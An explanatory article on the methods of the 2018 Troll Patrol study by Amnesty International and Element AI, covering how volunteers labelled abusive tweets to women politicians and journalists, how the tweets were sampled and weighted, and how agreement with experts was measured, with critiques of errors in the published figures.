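# How Amnesty International and Element AI measured abuse of women on Twitter: the methods of the 2018 Troll Patrol study

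## The project and what its volunteers were asked

In 2018, the human rights organisation Amnesty International and the Canadian software company Element AI studied abuse against women on Twitter in a project called Troll Patrol. Thousands of online volunteers read tweets from 2017 that mentioned any of 778 women politicians and journalists in the United Kingdom and the United States. They marked each tweet as abusive, problematic or neither. Element AI used their answers to estimate that 7.1% of all the tweets that mentioned the women were abusive or problematic.

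Amnesty wanted figures that Twitter held and would not publish. In *Fighting the Twitter Trolls*, her spring 2018 call for Amnesty volunteers, Milena Marin complained that the company had refused to release any data on how many abuse reports it received, how it responded to them or how it trained its moderators. Labelling tweets could fill only part of that gap, since a count of abusive tweets doesn't show how many of them users reported or what moderators then did. Amnesty's published findings, *Troll Patrol*, therefore present the study as a partial remedy. In December 2018, days before the results came out, Twitter released some enforcement figures. Users had reported 2.8 million accounts for abuse, and the company had acted on 248,000 of them, about 9%. Amnesty welcomed the release but objected that it counted accounts rather than tweets and sorted the reports into only two broad categories.

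Amnesty had tried to count abuse before, with software alone. At a weekend hackathon organised by the consultancy Accenture in 2017, data scientists searched tweets to women politicians for keywords. Marin recalled in *The People v Twitter Trolls* (2019), an episode of the ChangeMakers podcast, that the search produced many false positives because people also use bad words in a friendly way. Amnesty's researcher Azmina Dhrodia then published an analysis, *Unsocial Media* (2017), that used machine learning instead. It covered women Members of Parliament, and its classifier flagged 25,688 of 900,223 tweets. According to the accompanying note, *Methodology*, about 64% of the flagged tweets were truly abusive, which makes 16,440, and the classifier caught only about 44% of all abusive tweets, which puts the real total near 37,364. Amnesty published the uncorrected count of 25,688, almost a third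 below that total.

Volunteers would read the tweets for Troll Patrol. Amnesty recruited them, supplied the definitions, hosted the task on its own website and ran a forum for questions. Element AI's part went to its AI for Good department, 13 people in London under Julien Cornebise, who worked on the project unpaid. Yoshua Bengio and JF Gagné had founded the company in 2016, according to *"AI for Good" in R and Python Ecosystems*, a talk Cornebise (2019) gave at a conference of programmers. Before joining Element AI, Cornebise had volunteered at Amnesty, using machine learning to find destroyed villages in Darfur on satellite images, as he recounts in Response-ability's *Interview with Julien Cornebise*. For Troll Patrol, his team had to work out how many tweets the volunteers could read, which tweets to show them, and how to draw statistically sound conclusions from their answers.

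Element AI first drew a sample of the year's tweets and used a classifier to add more that looked abusive. The volunteers labelled the sample, and three specialists relabelled a small part of it as a check. Element AI then weighted the volunteers' labels so that the added tweets would not inflate the results, and extrapolated from them to all 14.5 million tweets that mentioned the women. It also trained a new classifier on the labels. Cornebise summarised the sequence on a slide as "ML to humans to ML to humans", where ML stands for machine learning.

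### The labelling task

The website, Amnesty Decoders, dates from June 2016. It uses micro-tasking, in which Amnesty splits a research job too big for its staff into very small pieces and hands them out online to volunteers, called Decoders. Anyone with a phone or a computer can take part. Decoders had already looked for burned villages on satellite images and worked through documents on oil spills in the Niger Delta. By the end of 2019, more than 50,000 people had completed over 3 million tasks, according to Amnesty International's *Large-scale Investigations Powered by Thousands of Digital Volunteers Worldwide* (2019). Abuse was harder to judge than burned villages. Marin told ChangeMakers that people interpret it differently and that the decision is "much more subjective".

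The Decoders came from more than 150 countries, and most were already members or supporters of Amnesty, according to *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues, 2018), the technical paper by staff of both organisations. People who join a human rights organisation may well be quicker to consider speech hostile than Twitter users at large. Many of the Decoders were also judging political discussion in a country where they did not live.

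A new Decoder watched a video tutorial and then saw tweets from the sample one at a time, in random order, with the account names hidden. For each tweet, the Decoder answered the question "Does the tweet contain problematic or abusive content?" with No, Problematic or Abusive. Each answer is a label, so a tweet that several Decoders read has several labels.

If the Decoder answered "No", the task ended. If they answered "Problematic" or "Abusive", they had to choose one or more types of content. They could then specify whether the medium was text, image, video or another attachment, or skip this last question. Some senders hide abuse in attachments to get past keyword monitoring, but few seem to have done so here, since text accounted for 94.1% of the answers and images for 4.3%.

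Decoders could open the definitions, with examples, at any point, and could flag a tweet that puzzled them. According to Amnesty International's *Designing Amnesty Decoders* (2020), a flag on Amnesty's platform opens a new forum post where other Decoders, volunteer moderators and Amnesty's researchers can discuss the case. These discussions helped people who were unsure, but because of them the labels on a much-discussed tweet may not have been independent of one another.

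Amnesty put warnings about the material on the website, in its publicity and in every email so that people could decide not to take part. Each time a volunteer labelled a tweet Abusive, the site showed a message. As Marin remembered it, Amnesty used the message to acknowledge that the volunteer had probably just read something nasty, and included the suggestion to "take a break and be kind to yourself". Jacqueline Wigfall, an American teacher who labelled about 15,000 tweets, described the forum to ChangeMakers as a sociable place where Decoders sent each other hearts and bouquets.

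### Two levels and seven types

Delisle and colleagues printed the definitions that the Decoders saw. Abusive content was defined as content that violates Twitter's own rules. It includes tweets that promote violence against people, or threaten them, because of their race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, age, disability or serious disease. The examples are physical or sexual threats, wishes for someone's death or physical harm, references to violent events, behaviour that incites fear, repeated slurs, epithets, racist and sexist tropes, and "other content that degrades someone".

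Problematic content is hurtful or hostile, "especially if it were repeated to an individual on multiple or cumulative occasions", but less intense than an abusive tweet. It can reinforce negative or harmful stereotypes about a group, such as a race or the followers of a religion. It may also silence individuals or groups.

The paper's main text mentions six types, but its appendix defines seven, counting Other, and its results cover all seven.

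| Type | Definition | Share of type answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism or misogyny | Insulting or abusive content aimed at women because of their gender, including content meant to shame, intimidate or degrade them; it can take the form of profanity, threats, slurs or epithets | 22% |
| Racism | Discriminatory, offensive or insulting content aimed at a woman because of her race, including attempts to attack, harm, belittle, humiliate or undermine her | 8% |
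| Ethnic or religious slur | Discriminatory, offensive or insulting content aimed at a woman because of her ethnic or religious identity | 5% |
| Physical threats | Direct or indirect threats of physical violence, and wishes for death, disease or serious physical harm | 5% |
| Homophobia or transphobia | Discriminatory, offensive or insulting content aimed at a woman because of her sexual orientation, gender identity or gender expression, including negative comments about bisexual, homosexual and transgender people | 2% |
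| Sexual threats | Direct or indirect threats of sexual violence, and wishes for rape or another sexual assault | 2% |
| Other | Problematic or abusive content outside the other types, such as attacks on disability, nationality, health, legal status or employment | 55% |

Amnesty's own examples show how hard it is to separate problematic content from abusive content. One tweet that its findings use to illustrate problematic content tells a woman to be a good girl and go and wash dishes. The tweet is mild compared with the rest of the material, but it is a sexist trope, and the list for abusive content includes sexist tropes, so a Decoder who followed the list literally could have answered Abusive. Another of the problematic examples calls a woman dumb three times and tells her to go back to Cuba. Here the type is as doubtful as the level, because a Decoder could defend racism, ethnic slur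 or Other, which covers nationality.

A hypothetical reply telling a politician that nobody asked for her opinion would be rude if sent once. If forty accounts sent it in an evening, or one account sent it every morning for a month, it would be exactly what the phrase about repetition is meant to cover. A Decoder cannot tell these situations apart, because the screen shows one tweet and none of the sender's earlier ones. Marin knew of this difficulty and told volunteers that content which does not seem so bad on its own can do harm through repetition. But the wording "if it were repeated" leaves the Decoder to imagine the repetition, and a Decoder could judge almost any rude tweet problematic that way.

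Amnesty International India's *Troll Patrol India* (2020), a later study, asked Decoders the same questions about tweets mentioning Indian politicians. It lists among its limitations that Decoders could not see the conversation around a tweet. It adds that, with names hidden, they could not tell whether a tweet attacked the politician or merely included her in a string of names. Hidden names also make it harder to identify the type of abuse. Racism is defined as content aimed at a woman because of her race, but Decoders did not know who the woman was.

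By August 2018 Decoders had answered No about 300,000 times, Problematic 28,000 times and Abusive 7,000 times. Roughly one label in ten was therefore Problematic or Abusive, and four out of five of those were Problematic, the weaker category. These counts can't be used to estimate how common abuse was, because Element AI had deliberately added likely-abusive tweets to the sample.

They also leave most of the material without a description. The shares in the table add up to 99%, so they must be shares of all type answers, not of tweets. Every positive label needed at least one type, so volunteers must have chosen Other in at least 55% of the positive labels, or about 19,000.

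Decoders most likely chose Other so often because the list has no category for plain insults. Its six named types cover threats and attacks on identity, but much of the hostility that politicians and journalists receive is neither. People call them liars or idiots, or say they should resign. A Decoder who finds such a tweet hostile enough to be problematic can only label it Other, and even the definition of Other does not mention plain insults. This explanation is an inference from the wording of the categories. Delisle and colleagues say only that most of the abuse is not easily classified. In the Indian study, which added casteism to the list, Decoders chose Other 74.1% of the time, and Amnesty International India also concluded that most of the content did not fit the categories neatly.

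The typology can support statements about racism or sexual threats, to the extent that Decoders recognised them, but it cannot show what most of the hostile tweets were about. Sexism or misogyny made up 22% of the type answers, which gives little support to the idea that abuse of women is mostly abuse of them *as* women. It would be just as hasty to conclude that most of the abuse had nothing to do with gender. Someone may call a woman an idiot because she is a woman without mentioning her gender, and the study had no comparison group of men that might have revealed this.

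### Twitter's objection

Twitter's criticism focused on the weaker category, "problematic". Walker (2018), in *1 in every 14 tweets directed at women journalists abusive or 'problematic'*, reported for the trade publication Press Gazette that Vijaya Gadde, who led legal, policy and trust and safety at Twitter, found the definition unclear. Gadde argued that companies have to define the scope of their policies carefully so that users know what they may post, and that free expression requires policies that are "clearly and narrowly drafted".

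Amnesty conceded in its findings that problematic tweets may be legitimate speech and that Twitter would not necessarily have to remove them. Amnesty counted them anyway, to show the range of hostility on the platform and because such tweets may have a cumulative effect on women's freedom to express themselves. Marin had told volunteers from the start that the project was not about forcing Twitter to take content down.

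The definition of "problematic" would be unworkable as a rule for moderators, since no user could know in advance whether a remark would be hurtful if other people repeated it. But Amnesty was using it for measurement, where a vague category is acceptable as long as readers know which numbers include it. The publicity did not always make this clear. The title of Amnesty International UK's press release, *Women abused on Twitter every 30 seconds* (2018), gives a rate that includes problematic tweets as well as abusive ones.

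### How many tweets, how many labels

The published accounts disagree about the size of the project.

| Source | Tweets | Labels | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, spring 2018 | not given | not given | over 5,000 |
| Delisle and colleagues, as of August 2018 | 157,000 | 337,000 | 4,537 |
| Amnesty International, final findings | 288,000 | not given | over 6,500 |
| Amnesty International UK, press release, December 2018 | 228,000 | not given | over 6,500 |
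| Marin in ChangeMakers, 2019 | 631,000 | probably the 631,000 | over 6,500 |

Some of these differences arise because labelling continued after August. The volunteer counts are harder to explain, because Marin reported more than 5,000 volunteers within three weeks of the launch and the paper gives a smaller number months later. The larger numbers probably include people who registered but never labelled anything; the press release says that 6,500 people "signed up".

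The 228,000 looks like a misprint for 288,000, since only one digit differs. But 288,000 is also hard to explain, because Delisle and colleagues describe a set of at most 275,000 tweets. Either the team added more later or the number counts something else. It could count mentions, so that a tweet naming two of the women counts twice. At the August ratio of mentions to tweets, 275,000 tweets would contain about 292,000 mentions, but the findings refer to unique tweets.

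Marin's figure of 631,000 "tweets" is more than twice the number in the sample. It makes sense as a count of labels, because 631,000 labels for 288,000 tweets is about 2.2 per tweet, close to the 2.1 from the August figures. The time spent is also consistent with this reading. Amnesty put the volunteers' work at 2,500 hours, or about 14 seconds per label, and the figures for India, 1,750 hours for 474,383 answers, give about 13 seconds per answer.

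If that reading is right, the project fell short of its plan to collect three labels for each tweet. (With 228,000 tweets the average would be 2.8 rather than 2.2, so the misprint matters.) In August, only about 73,000 of the 157,000 tweets had three or more labels, and these accounted for at least 219,000 of the 337,000 labels. That left at most 118,000 labels for the other 84,000 tweets, so at least 50,000 tweets, nearly a third of the total, had exactly one. Amnesty International wrote in its findings that several people analysed each tweet. That was not yet true in August, and with a final average of 2.2, many tweets could still have had only one label when the project ended.

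Fourteen seconds is about half the 30-second minimum that Marin had mentioned to volunteers. The pace is plausible, since nine labels in ten are No and take a single answer, but it leaves little time to look up a definition. Volunteers also did unequal amounts of work. Wigfall alone contributed 15,000 labels, or 2.4% of the total, while the average was 97 per volunteer.

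## Which women and which tweets: sampling and weighting

The 778 women in the study were members of the British Parliament, members of the United States Congress and journalists at seven news organisations. Each had an active, public Twitter account with fewer than a million followers. The follower limit excluded one British politician and three Americans. The British group included 22 women who left Parliament at the June 2017 election.

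Amnesty and Element AI picked the seven outlets to cover a range of political leanings. They included large newspapers, the right-wing American site Breitbart, the LGBT news site PinkNews and Gal-Dem, a British magazine by women and non-binary people of colour. Delisle and colleagues list the number of women from each group in an appendix, but their numbers do not match those in Amnesty's findings.

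| Group | Delisle and colleagues, appendix | Amnesty International, findings |
|---|---|---|
| British Parliament | 220 | not given |
| US Congress | 107 | not given |
| **All politicians** | **327** | **324** |
| The New York Times | 278 | not given |
| The Guardian | 124 | not given |
| Daily Mail | 78 | not given |
| The Sun | 54 | not given |
| Gal-Dem | 23 | not given |
| Breitbart | 16 | not given |
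| PinkNews | 9 | not given |
| **All journalists** | **582** | **454** |
| **Total** | **909** | **778** |

The main text counts 778 women, but the figures in the appendix add up to 909, and Delisle and colleagues do not explain the difference. Nearly all of it is in the number of journalists. A later Amnesty International press release, about the study of Indian politicians, gives a different count of the politicians in Troll Patrol, 323. Almost half of the journalists in the appendix work for The New York Times, but that proportion may not hold for the 454 journalists in the findings.

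Amnesty did not draw the women at random from a larger population, so the results describe only this group. Amnesty International notes that the figures would probably differ for other professions or countries. Element AI sampled tweets rather than women, so a woman counts in proportion to how often people mention her. This matters because one woman can receive a large share of the abuse. Amnesty International's *Black and Asian women MPs abused more online* reports that Diane Abbott alone received 31.61% of the abusive tweets in the earlier analysis of 177 women MPs.

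The follower limit probably affected the number of abusive tweets more than their share. *Online Abuse of UK MPs in 2015 and 2017* (Gorrell, Greenwood and colleagues, 2018) examined replies to British politicians before two general elections. Well-known politicians received more abusive replies because they received more replies of every kind. Once the researchers allowed for that, the best-known politicians were somewhat less likely to be abused. In 2017, about 2% of replies to male MPs were abusive, compared with 1.3% of replies to female MPs. Troll Patrol could not have detected such a difference, because it included no men.

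### From 14.5 million tweets to 275,000

In 2017, 14.5 million tweets mentioned at least one of the women, an average of almost 40,000 a day. Element AI obtained its data through Crimson Hexagon, a company with access to the Firehose, Twitter's full stream of public tweets. For each day, Crimson Hexagon supplied the total number of matching tweets and a sample of up to 10,000 of them, each equally likely to be included. The daily samples totaled 2.2 million tweets for the year.

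The daily limit left busy days underrepresented in the collection. A day with 100,000 mentions and a day with 10,000 would each supply 10,000 tweets, so a tweet from the busy day was only a tenth as likely to be collected. To correct this, Element AI drew 215,000 of the 2.2 million tweets in proportion to each day's true volume, a method called stratified sampling. That amounts to about 1.5% of each day's mentions, or roughly 1,480 tweets from the busy day and 148 from the quiet one. At that rate, 10,000 collected tweets would have been enough for any day with up to about 670,000 mentions.

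Element AI then added 60,000 tweets that a classifier had flagged as probably abusive. This brought the total to 275,000, the most the team expected the Decoders to get through with three labels per tweet. The team based this estimate on a pilot study of labelling speed, the planned length of the campaign and the volunteers' likely engagement.

### Adding likely-abusive tweets

The team added the flagged tweets because abuse is rare. If 7% of tweets are abusive or problematic, a Decoder who reads 1,000 random ones will answer No about 930 times. The other 70 or so will include very few of the rarer types, such as sexual threats. Delisle and colleagues worried that a plain random sample would waste the volunteers' effort and make estimates unstable.

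The filter was a Naive Bayes classifier, which estimates from labelled examples how often each word occurs in abusive and other tweets. It then combines the evidence from all the words in a new tweet, as if they occurred independently, to calculate whether the tweet is probably abusive.

Amnesty already had such a classifier from its 2017 analysis of women MPs. Its staff had reviewed a sample of the tweets the classifier flagged, and their corrections were used to train it further. It performed poorly on the Troll Patrol data. Delisle and colleagues compared it with the three specialists' labels, counting both abusive and problematic tweets as positive, and chose the setting that best balanced precision and recall. Precision, the share of flagged tweets that the specialists had labeled positive, was 40%. Recall, the share of the specialists' positive tweets that the classifier flagged, was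 27%. Measured against the volunteers' majority votes, precision was 13% and recall was 25%.

Both results were well below the 64% and 44% that *Methodology* gives for the women MPs. Part of the drop may have occurred because the classifier was trained on tweets to British politicians but was now also used on tweets to Americans and journalists. The wider definition of a positive tweet may also have contributed.

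Even a poor classifier does not bias the results, because the abusive tweets it missed could still enter the sample through the random draw of 215,000. They had a lower chance of being selected than flagged tweets, but Element AI knew how it had built the sample and could correct for the difference.

### The importance weights

The correction gives each tweet an importance weight, the number by which it counts in the results. Element AI sorted the tweets into groups by day, *d*, and by whether the classifier had flagged them, *k*. Write P for a share of all 14.5 million tweets and S for a share of the enriched sample. The general rule is to divide the probability of a tweet *t* in the population by its probability in the sample:

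w = P(t, k, d) / S(t, k, d)

Each probability is the share of the tweet's group multiplied by the probability of the tweet within that group:

w = [P(t | k, d) × P(k, d)] / [S(t | k, d) × S(k, d)]

Within a group, Element AI selected tweets without regard to what else they contained. The probability of a particular tweet within its group is therefore the same in the population and the sample, and the two terms cancel:

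**w = P(k, d) / S(k, d)**

If a group makes up 1% of the population but 4% of the sample, each of its tweets counts as a quarter of a tweet.

Element AI could find the sample shares by counting. To get the population shares, it multiplied each day's share of all mentions, which it knew from Crimson Hexagon's daily totals, by the share of that day's tweets that were flagged, which it estimated by running the classifier on the 2.2 million tweets.

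To estimate the percentage of abusive tweets, let *f* be 1 for an abusive tweet and 0 for any other. The estimate is the weighted average over the *n* tweets in the sample:

**estimate = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)**

Statisticians call this estimator self-normalised because it divides by the sum of the weights, so only their relative sizes matter. The formula also works when the volunteers have labelled only part of the sample, because the website showed the tweets in random order and the labelled part should have much the same composition as the whole.

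To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the classifier flags 10% of the tweets in the population, and 40% of flagged tweets and 3% of unflagged tweets are abusive. The true rate of abuse is 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 3% = 6.7%. Now suppose a team draws 1,000 tweets at random, of which 100 are flagged, and adds 280 more flagged tweets.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
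|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Tweets in the sample | 380 | 900 | 1,280 |
| Share of the sample | 29.7% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Abusive tweets in the sample | 152 | 27 | 179 |
| Weight of each tweet | 0.337 | 1.28 | |
| Abusive tweets after weighting | 51.2 | 34.6 | 85.8 |

Without weights, the team would report 179 abusive tweets out of 1,280, or 14.0%, more than twice the true rate. Weighting reduces the count to 85.8, or 6.7%. The team also has 179 abusive tweets to study, while a random sample of the same size would have contained about 86.

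In this example the weighted estimate is also more precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 0.57 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a plain random sample of 1,280 tweets. A plain random sample would need about 1,900 tweets to be as precise.

Troll Patrol probably did not gain precision in the same way. Delisle and colleagues define the added set as all the flagged tweets that remained in the 2.2 million after the random draw. Taken literally, this means the classifier flagged about 3% of tweets (60,000 of 1,985,000), close to the 2.85% it had flagged in the study of women MPs. A flagged tweet would then have a weight of about 0.12 and an unflagged one about 1.3, so the 60,000 extra tweets could do little to make the overall percentage more precise. They weren't needed for that either, because the 215,000 random tweets alone would determine a rate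 of 7% to within about 0.1 percentage points if every label were correct. The extra tweets were more useful as examples of abuse, for training a new classifier and for studying the rarer types.

### A mistake in the published formula

Equation 17 in the paper is wrong as printed. It is meant to give the share of a day's tweets that have a certain flag, but it divides the number of tweets with that flag on that day by the number with that flag on *all* days. This gives the probability of the day given the flag, whereas the weight requires the probability of the flag given the day. The correct denominator is the total number of tweets on that day.

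An example confirms this. Suppose the 2.2 million tweets include 66,000 flagged ones, and one day supplied 10,000 tweets, 300 of them flagged. The correct shares for that day are 3% flagged and 97% unflagged. The printed formula gives about 0.45% for each, although the two shares should add up to 100%.

Applying the printed formula to the invented example gives the flagged and unflagged groups equal influence and produces 21.5%, which is further from the truth than the unweighted figure. The surrounding text describes the right quantity, so the mistake may be only in the printed formula and not in Element AI's calculations. Delisle and colleagues printed the same formula in the workshop version of the paper.

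### The tweets that had disappeared

Weighting can restore the balance only among the tweets that Element AI obtained. The team collected its data in March 2018 and could not get tweets that had already been deleted or that came from accounts Twitter had since suspended. The data for early 2017 are probably the least complete, because tweets from that January had about fourteen months to disappear, compared with less than three for tweets from late December.

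The size of the loss is unknown. At 10,000 tweets a day, a full year would yield 3.65 million, and Element AI obtained 2.2 million. Days with fewer than 10,000 mentions also reduce the total, so the 40% shortfall cannot all be attributed to lost tweets. Delisle and colleagues do not report the daily totals needed to separate the two causes.

Amnesty International inferred from the missing tweets that "the true scale of abuse was even higher" than its results. Delisle and colleagues do not specify whether the 14.5 million includes tweets that later disappeared. If it doesn't, adding them could only increase the number of abusive tweets. If it does, Element AI's extrapolation already covers them, on the assumption that they were as abusive as the tweets that survived. The true number would then be higher only if the missing tweets were more abusive than the surviving ones. The same condition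 applies to the percentage of abusive tweets, whether or not the 14.5 million includes the missing ones.

Many tweets disappear for reasons unrelated to abuse. According to *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), a study of Twitter's data service for academics, 2–3% of tweets disappear within an hour, many probably because the author noticed a typo or had second thoughts. Of the missing tweets in that study, 43.7% came from accounts that had since gone private. Twitter also suspends accounts for spam, and if most of their tweets are not abusive, removing those tweets makes abuse a larger share of what is left.

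The best evidence against Amnesty's inference comes from Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*. He had collected 147 million tweets about 30 events as they happened, and in 2016 he tried to download them again. He could still get 81.4%, and their text was largely representative of the original collections. But he compared overall word frequencies, which would hardly change if half the tweets in a category disappeared and that category made up only a few per cent of the total. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) adds that some of the events, such as the Super Bowl, were not controversial, so fewer tweets about them would have broken Twitter's rules.

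Studies of hostile material find much heavier losses. Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, tried to retrieve tweets from 16 datasets that political scientists had published. On average, 78% of the tweets were still available in the ten datasets on ordinary subjects, but only 36% in the six on sensitive ones, such as hate speech. In one of the six, a collection of violent tweets from around the 2020 US election, only 16% of the tweets remained two years later, and more than half of the removals were due to account suspensions.

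Tweets had years to disappear from Küpfer's datasets, but months to disappear from Troll Patrol's. Gorrell and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they collected replies to British politicians as they were posted in spring 2017 and later checked the senders' accounts. They found that 8% of the accounts that had sent at least three abusive tweets had closed, compared with 2% of those that had sent none.

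These rates allow a rough estimate of the bias. If 8% of abusive or problematic tweets and 2% of the others had disappeared, Element AI's estimate of 7.1% would correspond to an original share of about 7.5%. With Küpfer's survival rates of 36% and 78%, the original share would have been about 14%.

The lower figure is more plausible for Troll Patrol because it comes from a similar period and similar material, though it may be too low. It leaves out individual tweets that disappeared from accounts that stayed open. Gorrell and colleagues also identified abuse with a list of 404 terms, which missed more than half of the insults in a test on other online comments. Some abusive senders must have ended up in the comparison group, so the difference in account closures would look smaller than it was. Amnesty was probably right that the true rate was higher, but the evidence from 2017 suggests it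 was only modestly higher.

More of the tweets disappeared after March 2018. Delisle and colleagues expected Amnesty to publish at least the web addresses of the tweets along with the labels. Anyone who used such a list to download the sample again would get fewer tweets than the Decoders saw, and those tweets would probably be less abusive on average.

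## How far volunteers and experts agreed

Amnesty and Element AI checked the labels for agreement, meaning whether volunteers who read the same tweet gave the same answer, and for accuracy, meaning whether the volunteers' answers matched those of three specialists. Three volunteers who don't recognise a British slur may all wrongly answer No, while a group that splits two to one may still have a correct majority.

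### Fleiss' kappa and the intra-class correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs of labels that match, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If nine labels in ten are No, two volunteers who answered at random in those proportions would match most of the time. Fleiss' kappa subtracts this chance agreement.

Suppose a tweet has N labels, of which *x* are No, *y* are Problematic and *z* are Abusive. The share of matching pairs is

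**r = [x(x − 1) + y(y − 1) + z(z − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]**

For two No labels and one Problematic, r is 1/3, because one of the three possible pairs matches. Let P be the average of r over all tweets, and let C be the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squared shares of the three answers. Then

**kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)**

Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

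Kappa ignores the order of the answers. A tweet labelled No, No, Problematic gets the same score as one labelled No, No, Abusive, although the second disagreement is wider. The intra-class correlation (ICC) accounts for the order by coding No as 0, Problematic as 1 and Abusive as 2. The variance of the labels is then 1/3 for the first tweet and 4/3 for the second, so the second disagreement counts four times as much. By convention, this coding treats the step from No to Problematic as equal to the step from Problematic to Abusive.

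Let V_w be the average variance among labels on the same tweet, and V_b the variance of the tweets' average scores, multiplied by N. The formula that Delisle and colleagues used is

**ICC = (V_b − V_w) / (V_b + (N − 1)V_w)**

The result estimates how much of the variation in the labels comes from real differences between tweets. (The paper describes it the wrong way round, as the variation that differences between tweets do *not* explain.)

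| Question | Kappa, volunteers | ICC, volunteers | Kappa, experts | ICC, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content problematic or abusive? | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| What type of content is it? | 0.16 | none | 0.74 | none |

The type question has no ICC because the types have no order.

### One volunteer or three?

The paper's appendix gives the formula for ICC(1,1), the reliability of a single rater, but mislabels it "icc(1,k)", the reliability of an average over several raters. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979), which Delisle and colleagues cite for the method, gives the formula for ICC(1,k) as (V_b − V_w) / V_b. If the team used the formula it printed, 0.35 is the reliability of one volunteer's answer.

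The difference is considerable. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Shrout and Fleiss recommend for converting between the two, gives the reliability of an average of *m* ratings when a single rating has reliability R:

**reliability of the average = mR / [1 + (m − 1)R]**

If the figure for one volunteer is 0.35, it rises to 0.52 for two and 0.62 for three. If 0.35 were instead the figure for three volunteers, the figure for one would be only 0.15.

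Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call reliability poor when the value is below 0.5 and moderate when it is from 0.5 to 0.75. By that rule of thumb, the reliability of a single volunteer's label was poor and that of the average of three was moderate. Koo and Li apply their bands to the confidence interval, which Delisle and colleagues did not publish, but the interval must be narrow because the volunteers' calculation included about 73,000 tweets. The shortage of labels is a bigger concern. In August 2018 at least 50,000 tweets had only one label, so the lower, single-label reliability applies to them.

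The experts' true figure may be higher than 0.70. The formula, ICC(1,1), fits a study in which different people rate each tweet, as the volunteers did, but the same three experts rated every tweet in their sample. Shrout and Fleiss warn that ICC(1,1) underestimates reliability on average when the same people rate everything.

### Why a kappa of 0.26 can mean 86% agreement

The label counts that Delisle and colleagues published make it possible to estimate how often volunteers gave the same answer. No made up 89.6% of the labels, Problematic 8.4% and Abusive 2.1%. Their squares add up to about 0.81, so two volunteers would match 81% of the time by chance. That leaves only 19 percentage points for kappa to measure, and a kappa of 0.26 means that the volunteers gained about a quarter of them:

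0.81 + 0.26 × 0.19 = 0.86

Volunteers therefore agreed on roughly 86% of pairs. The figure is approximate because the counts are rounded and cover all labelled tweets, while the kappa covers only tweets with three or more labels.

The ICC gives large disagreements four times the weight of small ones, so together with kappa it determines approximately how many of each there were.

| Two labels on the same tweet | By chance | Volunteers, estimated |
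|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 81% | 86% |
| One step apart | 15% | 12% |
| No and Abusive | 4% | 2% |

Volunteers had half as many large disagreements as chance would produce, but only a fifth fewer small ones. Most of their disagreements involved the category Problematic, whose definition leaves the most to the reader's judgment.

The 86% figure, however, overstates how well volunteers agreed about abuse, because most of it comes from two people agreeing that a tweet was neither problematic nor abusive. The same figures imply that when one volunteer labelled a tweet Problematic or Abusive, a second volunteer did so only 33% to 44% of the time. That is well above the 10% expected by chance, but a hostile tweet's label still depended heavily on who read it.

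Volunteers agreed even less on the type of content, with a kappa of 0.16. If each type answer counts separately, chance agreement is about 36%, and this kappa means that volunteers chose the same type a little under half the time. This estimate is rougher than the last because volunteers could tick several types, while ordinary Fleiss' kappa allows only one category per rater. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* proposes a version for questions that allow several answers. Delisle and colleagues don't explain how they handled the problem or which tweets they included.

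The study reports more agreement on the presence of abuse than on its type, but its table shows this only for the volunteers. The experts agreed more on type (kappa 0.74) than on presence (0.54). Perhaps the tweets that several experts considered hostile were also the clearest cases, and the experts knew the categories well. The volunteers' low agreement on type matters more for the study, because it makes any figure for racism or sexual threats based on their answers less reliable than the figure for abuse overall.

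### The three experts and their sample

The panel consisted of Amnesty's researcher on online abuse against women, Amnesty's manager of Troll Patrol and one outside expert on online abuse. Element AI drew the panel's 1,000 tweets from those that exactly three volunteers had labelled by 8 June 2018. It took 500 from the tweets that Amnesty's old classifier had flagged as abusive and Crimson Hexagon's software had rated negative, and 500 from the remaining tweets.

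That makes 1,000 tweets, the number in Amnesty International's findings and in one of the paper's captions. In the paper's main text, however, the number of tweets the experts labelled is 568. The experts may have finished only 568 of the 1,000 when the team wrote that passage, but neither document explains the difference.

This sample complicates the comparison with the volunteers, because kappa depends on how common each answer is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes", and 0.77 when the agreements split 27 to 26. Half of the experts' tweets came from the likely-abusive group, so the experts probably gave a more even mix of answers than the volunteers, which tends to raise kappa.

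If, for example, the experts answered No 78% of the time, Problematic 17% and Abusive 5%, a kappa of 0.54 would correspond to agreement on about 83% of pairs, slightly less than the volunteers' 86%. Weighting the tweets would remove much of this effect, but Delisle and colleagues do not specify whether they did so before calculating kappa. The team could have made a fairer comparison by calculating both kappas on the same tweets, since every tweet in the experts' sample already had three volunteer labels. The experts may well have agreed with each other more than the volunteers did, but the published figures are not enough to determine by how much.

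The standard was the majority answer of three experts, two of whom worked for Amnesty and could therefore outvote the outsider. Amnesty wrote the definitions, so its staff were well placed to judge whether volunteers had applied them as intended. Their majority on the panel is no great drawback for that purpose, but it is one if the labels are supposed to show that a tweet was abusive in a sense that Twitter or the public would accept. Nobody from Twitter was on the panel, although the definition of abusive content relied on Twitter's rules. The paper doesn't give separate results for the outside expert, which would have shown whether the Amnesty majority affected the standard.

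Other projects define expertise differently. *The Uli Dataset* (2023), a collection of gendered abuse from India, centres its labelling on the lived experience of abuse. On that view, a woman who receives such tweets may recognise things that a researcher misses.

### The volunteers against the experts

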